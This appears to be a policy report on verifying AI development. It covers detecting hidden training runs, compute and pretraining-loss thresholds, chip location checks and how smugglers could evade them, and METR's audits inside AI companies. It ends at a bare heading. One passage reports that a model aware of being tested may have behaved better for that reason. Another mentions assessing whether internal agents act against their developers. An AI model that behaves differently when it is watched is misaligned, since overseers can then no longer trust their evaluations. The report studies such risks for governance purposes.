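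On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. This figure doesn't measure how reliably hidden sites can be detected, because Epoch AI favors large sites, mostly in the United States, whose owners had little reason to hide them. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss sites below 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. A government hiding a project could choose such a building and keep the permits secret.

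Trade records can point to chip smuggling, but they do not show where the chips ended up. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each.

### Telling what the chips are doing

Finding an AI data center does not show that anyone is training a model there. Epoch AI defines these sites as places where companies may experiment on, train or deploy models, and all three uses need the same chips, cooling and power lines.

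Power use over time could help identify a training run, but a satellite photograph shows only the equipment and can't capture the changing load. An electricity company could install a fast power meter like the one Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated, but in a rival state the company would probably answer to the government under suspicion. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat, but other kinds of heavy computing also produce heat.

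Outsiders often don't know who is using a data center, because AI companies rent much of their compute under secret terms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the compute each developer uses separately from the compute it owns. Outsiders who know a data center's capacity and how long it has operated can put an upper limit on the size of any training run completed there, but it may have been used only to answer customers' questions.

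### Ten thousand chips or a hundred thousand

How easily an outsider could notice a run depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish it. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40 percent of that capacity on useful work. Suppose also that servers, networking and cooling double the 700 watts that an H100 draws by itself. (Epoch AI's overhead figures imply a factor of about 2.1 for a large cloud company.)

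| Chips | Useful operations per second | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 290 days | 14 MW |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 29 days | 140 MW |

Both runs use about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity, so using fewer chips costs the developer time but no extra energy.

The smaller site is far below the 100 MW at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes weak. Its 10,000 chips would be just as hard to notice inside a well-known data center. Six sources' figures for the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, range from 139 to 190 MW, a gap more than three times what 10,000 chips would draw. The chips would also be only about 0.05 percent of the world's stock, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May.

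The larger site would need about as much power as one of the Abilene buildings. Somebody watching from above should notice it during construction, which takes many months even for the fastest large projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that some go from empty land to operation in under two years. Once the site is running, the training would take only 29 days, which leaves little time to investigate and respond.

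A slow run carries its own risks for a government trying to hide it. Over 290 days, staff have more opportunities to talk and spies have more time to hear about the project. The finished model will also use methods more than nine months old.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that developers may need less compute than outsiders had thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Four days earlier, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise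 Costs* (2026).

Outsiders who know the hardware can estimate the total computation used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the maximum speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the run. They can be wrong about any of the four. The maximum speed depends partly on the number format the developer uses, because chips usually perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

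Outsiders who know a model's size and how much data it was trained on can estimate the computation used in training. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data.

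When the developer publishes neither number, outsiders must infer them. Vladimir Nesov, who writes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the Opus 4 series of Claude models initially took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He worked partly from Anthropic's prices, guessing the profit margin to estimate the cost of producing a token, then guessing how efficiently the chips work to estimate the number of weights. After the disclosure, he revised several of these assumptions in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

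| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token (*N*) | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per weight | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Operations (6*ND*) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁵ |

The estimate falls by a factor of four even though neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two. This is because outsiders usually assume that developers train larger models on proportionally more text, so an error in the number of weights causes an equal error in the amount of text, and the two errors multiply.

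Financial data cannot reveal the size of a company's largest training run, even if total spending doubles, because a large run can be a small share of the total. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million H100-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $140 million, or 1.4 percent of the quarter's spending.

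The disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Other companies may also use more than that, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI did for Grok 4.

### Thresholds set too high

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer could now train a leading model below that threshold. Kaplan also argues that if AI research keeps becoming more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

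A lower threshold would cover more of these models. Anthropic has asked for 10²⁵ since June 2026, so the disclosure also supports the company's own policy. Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer companies an advantage. A threshold that also depended on a company's revenue or total compute would reduce this problem, but it would not work against a secret project that reports neither.

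The disclosure also makes detection by size less reliable. If a leading model takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the 14 MW site in the earlier example could train one in 145 days instead of 290. backslashN, the forum user whose post Nesov was answering, thinks this is bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Plan A, a proposal for one such agreement, would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors were already monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

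Nesov is less pessimistic and argues that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods discovered since have made training three times as efficient. Reproducing it would still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching its successors would take more. The argument is reasonable, but both numbers are guesses of the kind Kaplan has just corrected.

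A secret project would also need to know how to train so efficiently. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need vast amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A project that had to discover the methods itself might therefore need far more chips than its final run requires. A project that had stolen the methods could skip most of the experiments, so protecting the methods also makes secret projects easier to detect.

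### More efficient algorithms and scattered chips

Further gains in efficiency would shrink the site an observer has to find. If new methods cut the compute for a given model by a factor of three, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need only 3.3 × 10²⁵. Ten thousand chips could complete it in under 100 days, or 3,300 chips could do so in 290 days while drawing less than 5 MW.

A small project may not get the full benefit of algorithmic improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many of them help little, or even do harm, in small runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique saves only about 10 percent of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. This would hold back someone with a few computers, but a hidden site with thousands of chips could reach the scale where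 such techniques work.

Distributed training would let a developer split a run among several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would have the same computing power as a single 10,000-chip site, and each would draw 1.4 MW, about 1 percent of the power of one building at Abilene. MIRI is uncertain whether intelligence services could find sites this small.

The sites would have to exchange updates, but methods such as DiLoCo let them do so much less often. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, each training step lasts ten seconds, and the sites exchange updates every 500 steps. Each site would then send a terabyte about every 83 minutes, or 1.6 gigabits a second on average, which a commercial fiber line could carry. This assumes that the method works well at such a scale, but the DiLoCo experiment by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, described earlier, used only four chips.

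Scattering the chips also makes it harder to measure the run. Epoch AI generally treats buildings more than 10 kilometers apart as separate data centers, so an observer could find all ten sites without realizing that they were being used to train the same model. Each would contribute only 10²⁵ operations to a run of 10²⁶. Ansari notes that workload classifiers become less accurate when a developer divides training among cloud providers. But ten sites need ten power connections and more staff, so outsiders have more chances to learn about the project.

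### Limiting pretraining loss instead

A limit on capability would avoid the problem that a fixed amount of compute produces better models every year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing such a limit partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning rewards it for tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

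Researchers measure the loss by giving the pretrained model text it has not seen and recording the probability *p* it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, so better predictions give a lower loss. A model that gave the correct token a 50 percent chance every time would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same result on another scale, as *e* raised to the power of the loss.

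*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki asking developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. According to 机器之心, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November.

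*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, the next models would reach a loss of 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model, and 0.68 after four months.

Kaplan supports publishing these figures and released Anthropic's own, but sees several problems with using them as a limit. The most serious is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

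| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with larger and stronger pretrained bases had better misalignment scores, ranging from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may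 have behaved better for that reason.

Companies could make their models' loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

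Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a page equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the second will have a 20 percent lower loss per token. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this distortion.

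They are more concerned that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit prevented their use. If somebody stole those algorithms, or the limit ended, capabilities could rise very quickly. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, and would prefer to combine it with limits on algorithmic research. Kaplan would keep using loss as an early warning and also track capabilities after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

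An outsider cannot measure a model's pretraining loss from satellite images or electricity bills, and usually cannot measure it from the finished product either. The measurement requires text that was not in the training data and a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who could run this test if given the necessary access, but a government running a secret project would not admit them.

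## Chip location verification, from paper estimate to commercial use

Location verification checks the current location of a chip that the seller has already recorded. Satellite images can reveal a data center, but they can't show whether the chips inside came from a smuggler. Location verification is the only mechanism for governing AI chips that has gone from a desk study to wide commercial use, so researchers can compare early predictions about it with a working product.

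### Turning a delay into a distance

The timing check outlined earlier depends on a landmark, a server at a known location that times the chip's signed replies. The chip's owner can add delay but can't remove it, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one proves very little about where the chip is.

Suppose a company in Singapore buys chips, and a regulator suspects they are now in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A challenge from Singapore and the chip's reply would travel 5,200 kilometers in total, which takes light in a vacuum 17.3 milliseconds. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply within 17 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen. Light in optical fiber is about a third slower, so a reply from Shenzhen by cable would take at least 26 milliseconds.

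The same reply would not rule out all of China, because the southern tip of Hainan island is only about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. To exclude the whole country, the regulator would have to base the limit on the distance to China's nearest point, which would lower it to about 13 milliseconds.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) separates this yes-or-no question from the harder problem of finding a chip that could be anywhere. To find a chip, several landmarks each calculate its maximum distance from them, and the chip must be where the resulting circles overlap. Adding delay helps a cheat because it enlarges the circles. IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers shifted a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometers, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. A yes-or-no check avoids this problem by counting every late reply as a failure.

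Other ways of locating a chip are more precise but easier to fool. Researchers built a device for about $200 that fakes GPS signals, and data centers tend to block the real signals. A separate attack costing less than $120 defeated a system that located a device from the networks around it.

### Detours, false alarms and the number of landmarks

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to a server in New York might pass through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, traveling 11,050 kilometers instead of 7,500. Some routes are so much worse that a signal took slightly longer to go from Seoul to Shanghai and back than from Seoul to Bratislava and back, although Bratislava is about nine times farther away.

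Detours in a signal's route add delay, which can make a chip seem farther from a landmark than it is. In one of IAPS's examples, a chip is in Tokyo, the nearest landmark is in Osaka, and the measured delay is 4.665 milliseconds each way. A signal moving at fiber speed could have traveled at most 933 kilometers in that time, which rules out China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, it could have traveled 1,400 kilometers. Shanghai is only about 1,360 kilometers from Osaka, so the chip would fail this stricter test even though it is in Tokyo. After trying the vacuum limit on real delays, IAPS thought chips that were where they were reported to be might fail more than half the time.

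Repeating the test helps with network congestion, because congestion only adds delay and the verifier can keep the fastest reply. If half of all replies were late at random, all ten replies in a ten-round test would be late about once in a thousand tests. Repetition doesn't help if the network route is always indirect, because that slows every reply.

If signals always take an indirect route, the landmark must be closer to the chip. In the table, the regulator is assumed to use the vacuum limit, while real signals travel through fiber along a route 1.5 times as long as the straight line. Under these assumptions, an honest chip passes only if its distance from the landmark is less than about 44 percent of the distance from the landmark to the territory the regulator wants to rule out.

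| Landmark | Territory to rule out | Time limit | Farthest honest chip that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, 2,000 km | 13 ms | 890 km |
| Bangkok | Yunnan, 800 km | 5.3 ms | 360 km |
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad, 100 km | 0.67 ms | 44 km |

These distances allow no time for the chip to compute its signature. If signing took one millisecond, even a chip in the same building as the Gdańsk landmark would fail the location check.

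IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough to cover the world. The Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each, because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each landmark might cover one large city or a small region. This count seems low for a system that uses the vacuum limit, which would require another landmark in IAPS's Tokyo example.

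### How a smuggler could beat the check

A regulator could reduce false alarms by allowing a longer delay. In IAPS's second example, a Japanese company resells its chip to a buyer in Shanghai, and the one-way delay to Osaka rises to 24.24 milliseconds. A limit of 10 milliseconds would distinguish the Tokyo chip from the Shanghai one in ordinary traffic. But a direct private cable from Shanghai to Osaka could carry a signal in 6.8 milliseconds, so a smuggler with such a cable would pass the check.

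Companies lease unused optical fiber (dark fiber). IAPS put the price of one strand between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk at roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is small compared with the $30 million that 1,000 H100s would cost. It also found that existing research mostly assumed nobody would lease such fiber. Only the limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum rules out every such shortcut, but chips that are where their owners say they are fail that limit most often.

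Someone could also take over a landmark and make it report false times. IAPS cites a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved a machine's apparent location by about 700 kilometers. One compromised landmark might be enough to defeat a yes-or-no check if a single quick reply clears a chip. Landmarks inside China would give more precise locations, but Chinese agents could reach them more easily.

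A smuggler who has extracted the chip's private key needs none of these methods, unless fingerprinting can expose the substitute machine.

Smugglers can also keep a chip offline. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a typical scheme in which a shell company in Malaysia imports chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. By the time the chips stopped responding to location checks, the regulator would have nobody to question. Chips can also be offline for legitimate reasons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing checks offer little visibility during shipping and storage, before anyone has switched the chips on.

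IAPS expected its system to deter companies that fear discovery, and probably those willing to spend heavily on cheating as long as they aren't caught. The system would mostly create extra work for a government that doesn't mind discovery. Brass and Aarne compare it to a spam filter, which is worth having even though skilled senders get past it. The comparison is fair for casual resellers but less so for the organized schemes that move most of the chips, because one successful method can be used on thousands of chips.

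### The H100 demonstration

The 2024 study argued that existing chips contained the necessary security hardware, so a software or firmware update would be enough. The later demonstration on H100s supported this. According to Transformer, the demonstration used landmarks running on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines. A verifier might rent landmarks instead of installing them, but it would then have to trust Google about where the machines are.

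Advocates have sometimes cited the demonstration for claims that a prototype cannot support. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) cited it in calling delay-based checks one of the most promising solutions to smuggling. The demonstration is good evidence that the checks can be built, but it does not show that they will work against smugglers, who will change their methods.

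### CSET's comparison of methods

In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared location checks with the alternatives. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team considered physical inspections, video inspections, chips sent in by mail, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

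CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. The two methods work well together because pings are cheap to repeat but ambiguous, and a visit, though expensive, can usually settle whether a chip is there. *Near-Term Verification Methods* also proposes starting with delay checks, then using video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. It warns that an owner could use AI to fake the video.

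The CSET team modeled the cost of each method, and the number of diverted chips it would find, in more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is strong evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one convenient assumption. But the scenarios are combinations of assumptions, so we can't learn how often real smugglers would beat the pings by running more of them.

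CSET gives location verification qualified support, saying that its limitations have had too little attention and reduce its net value. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026), which relies on a Tech Times account of the study, CSET puts ping accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to tell apart two nearby data centers.

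Pings also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent chips that never leave Malaysia, and the chips would pass every location check. This is a larger limitation than the 20 miles, because no improvement in timing would fix it.

Feldgoise says that the checks would produce leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET therefore wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, to first let companies choose among qualifying methods. BIS could mandate particular methods after a testing period.

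### Why the cost estimates differ

Servers account for most of the cost in IAPS's 2024 estimate of under $1 million. Brass and Aarne tentatively estimated that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Three dozen landmarks would then cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years, which fits their total.

A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is much higher. It calls for 100 to 500 landmarks near the world's major data centers, at about $25,000 a year each.

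| | IAPS, 2024 | Later IAPS estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | Several dozen (36 assumed here) | 100 to 500 |
| Cost per landmark over three years | $7,500 to $22,500 | $75,000 |
| Total over three years | $270,000 to $810,000 | $7.5 million to $37.5 million |

Part of the increase comes from putting landmarks close to the chips, which a verifier would have to do to use a strict time limit without failing many honest customers. The rest comes from a higher price per landmark, which could come back down if the verifier rented cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration.

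CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", but it is describing a larger system than the one behind the first IAPS figure. In CSET's design, a single body would know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. An independent operator would run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, and inspectors would investigate alarms. The inspections alone could cost more than IAPS's entire budget. If the system raised 1,000 alarms a year and each visit cost $5,000, the inspections would cost $5 million a year.

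Even the highest of these cost figures is small compared with the value of the smuggling the system is meant to disrupt. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 each, 450,000 chips would be worth $13.5 billion, or $6.75 billion a year. A system costing $12.5 million a year would cost about 0.2 percent of that. Whether to build one should depend on how much smuggling it would catch.

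### What Fleet Intelligence measures and who controls it

NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, five months after announcing it. In its announcement, NVIDIA presented it mainly as a maintenance tool. It tracks power use, temperature, memory traffic and errors, so that customers can save energy and replace failing parts early. These uses give honest customers a reason to install it that they would not have for a pure tracking tool.

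The customer installs a program called an agent on each server, and the agent sends readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. TechSpot reports that operators can view their whole fleet, a single site or one machine, and see where the chips are. NVIDIA's *User Interface Guide* says the display covers servers that the customer has enrolled, so a server without the agent doesn't appear.

The agent's code is open, so customers can check what it collects. According to Tom's Hardware, the software only monitors chips, so NVIDIA could not use it to switch off any that turned up in China. It could probably use the data to work out how they got there. Brass and Aarne imagined regulators might disable or slow down a chip that failed its check. NVIDIA's product can do neither, which probably makes it easier to sell abroad.

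It is less clear how the tool establishes location, which NVIDIA's attestation does not provide. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the system uses server readings and communication delays. If NVIDIA times signed replies against strict limits, the physical argument from the Singapore example applies. If the location comes mostly from what the customer's own server reports, the tool is closer to the inventory software that CSET judged insecure. NVIDIA's announcements do not make clear which method the tool uses.

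According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, the tool monitors NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but provides attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It therefore leaves out the signature for Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, although researchers had demonstrated signed location checks on the H100.

CSET proposes that a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. With Fleet Intelligence, the customer controls the agent and the chip's seller controls the service. BIS gets the records when it conducts an audit. A seller that finds its customers breaking the rules may have to report its own sales, so this arrangement creates the conflict CSET wanted to prevent.

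### The requirement for foreign cloud companies

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-center chips and that NVIDIA will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier described a similar condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia seeking official partner status.

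The announcement came in the week that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about chips reaching China, so the company had a strong reason to show progress. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA did not give a start date, list the chips covered or set a penalty for cloud companies that refuse. NVIDIA also did not say what share of its chips the 100,000 represent.

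Even if each covered chip counted as two or three H100s, the total would be only 1 to 1.5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates existed worldwide in May. It is also less than a quarter of the number of chips that smugglers may have taken into China in two years.

Customers may accept the tool if it helps them buy chips. New US rules require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a Malaysian office, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would adopt the tool if that got its customers approved. He also worried that extra checks would slow down honest buyers. One reseller is weak evidence about the market, but his reasoning suggests that companies with no interest in being tracked could accept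 it to get a license.

### Predictions that commercial use has tested

| Early prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Existing chips need only new software | Supported by the H100 demonstration and by the release of Fleet Intelligence |
| A company could deploy it within months | Supported: general release came about five months after the announcement |
| Customers would install it | Partly supported: more than 100,000 chips, mostly before any general requirement |
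| It would cost under $1 million over several years | Untested: the tool is free to customers, and NVIDIA has not said what it costs to run |
| False alarms would be manageable | Untested: NVIDIA has not published an error rate |
| It would catch or deter smugglers | Untested: NVIDIA has reported no smuggled chip that the tool found |

The predictions about engineering and speed have held up well. Transformer cited an IAPS estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months, while critics of a legal mandate pointed out that major changes to a chip take two to three years. Both may be right, because NVIDIA shipped software without redesigning its chips. The five months from announcement to release understate the development time, since NVIDIA must have begun work before the announcement.

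Commercial use has revealed almost nothing about determined smugglers. Most of the 100,000 chips probably belong to customers who chose to install the agent, and a smuggler has good reason not to install it. If the tool never found a chip in the wrong place, that would mainly show that honest companies keep their chips where they said they would.

The new requirement improves on this by covering some companies that might not have volunteered, but smuggled chips also travel by other routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to trace how restricted NVIDIA chips probably still reach China. Chinese universities acquire some, others pass through Southeast Asia, and one importer already under US scrutiny had handled $4.6 billion worth of chips. A rule for neoclouds would not cover a university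 or a shell company that never enrolls its chips.

NVIDIA's site visits could provide some of the missing evidence. If NVIDIA visited 300 randomly chosen enrolled sites and always found the chips where the tool had placed them, the tool's error rate for such customers would probably be below 1 percent. Criminal cases would be a harder test. Investigators and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes without relying on the tool. For chips recovered in future cases, NVIDIA could check how many were enrolled, when each one stopped reporting, and whether any still appeared to be in a permitted country after reaching China.

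## Trial assessments inside AI companies

The best evidence on whether outside evaluation of AI models is feasible comes from trials in which a company gives evaluators access. NVIDIA could test customer demand for its tracking tool by releasing it, but outside evaluation has no comparable market test.

For such evaluation to work as governance, tests must measure the dangerous ability itself, and models must behave the same way in tests as in actual use. Evaluators need access to the right models and records, the skill to interpret them, and enough time to finish before the company starts relying on a model. Somebody also needs the authority to act on a bad result. Trials in 2026 made more progress on access than on any other requirement.

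### What an auditor can conclude at each level

Brundage and colleagues' auditing framework has four AI assurance levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's findings.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system from outside, plus a few internal documents | How that system performed, relying heavily on what the company says | Achievable |
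| AAL-2 | Months; a partial view inside key systems, compute records, staff interviews | Whether the company's wider practices match its claims, barring deliberate fraud | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | The same, with a better chance of catching subtle errors and deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; full understanding of systems, hardware and management | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

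Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most when the company might be lying. At AAL-2, an auditor can rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use. This should catch honest mistakes. But the company may run internal research models with fewer safeguards, and an auditor who never sees them can misjudge the company even after assessing its main product correctly. AAL-2 could therefore suit a domestic regulator dealing with mostly cooperative companies. A treaty would need AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues describe as "treaty-grade".

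### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, has run several of the trials. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

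In a later assessment, from August 12 to October 29, METR used mainly company records to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of this access as unprecedented. The access included forecasts of a future model's performance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not able to.

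This trial doesn't fully match any one assurance level. Its length, interviews and internal records resemble AAL-2, but AAL-2 also includes hands-on work with the models, and METR investigated one question rather than the whole company.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

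| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analyzing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would have added 0.8. It would have added only 0.24 if the new pace is 1.3, and 1.6 if the new pace is 3. AI's contribution could therefore vary almost sevenfold even if the 80 percent were exactly right.

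### What access revealed

METR's estimate improved with access to more of Anthropic's internal models. Mowshowitz notes that it rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when the data included them. According to Brinsa, those models also made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a single jump.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, and it found a difference that outsiders could not have detected from the public report. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

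METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this finding 16 weeks after that date, on November 5. If Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, those 16 weeks would have brought about as much progress as 32 weeks at the old pace. An assessment this slow can correct the record but comes too late to serve as an early warning.

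In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the company's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

### Why more access would not settle the measurement

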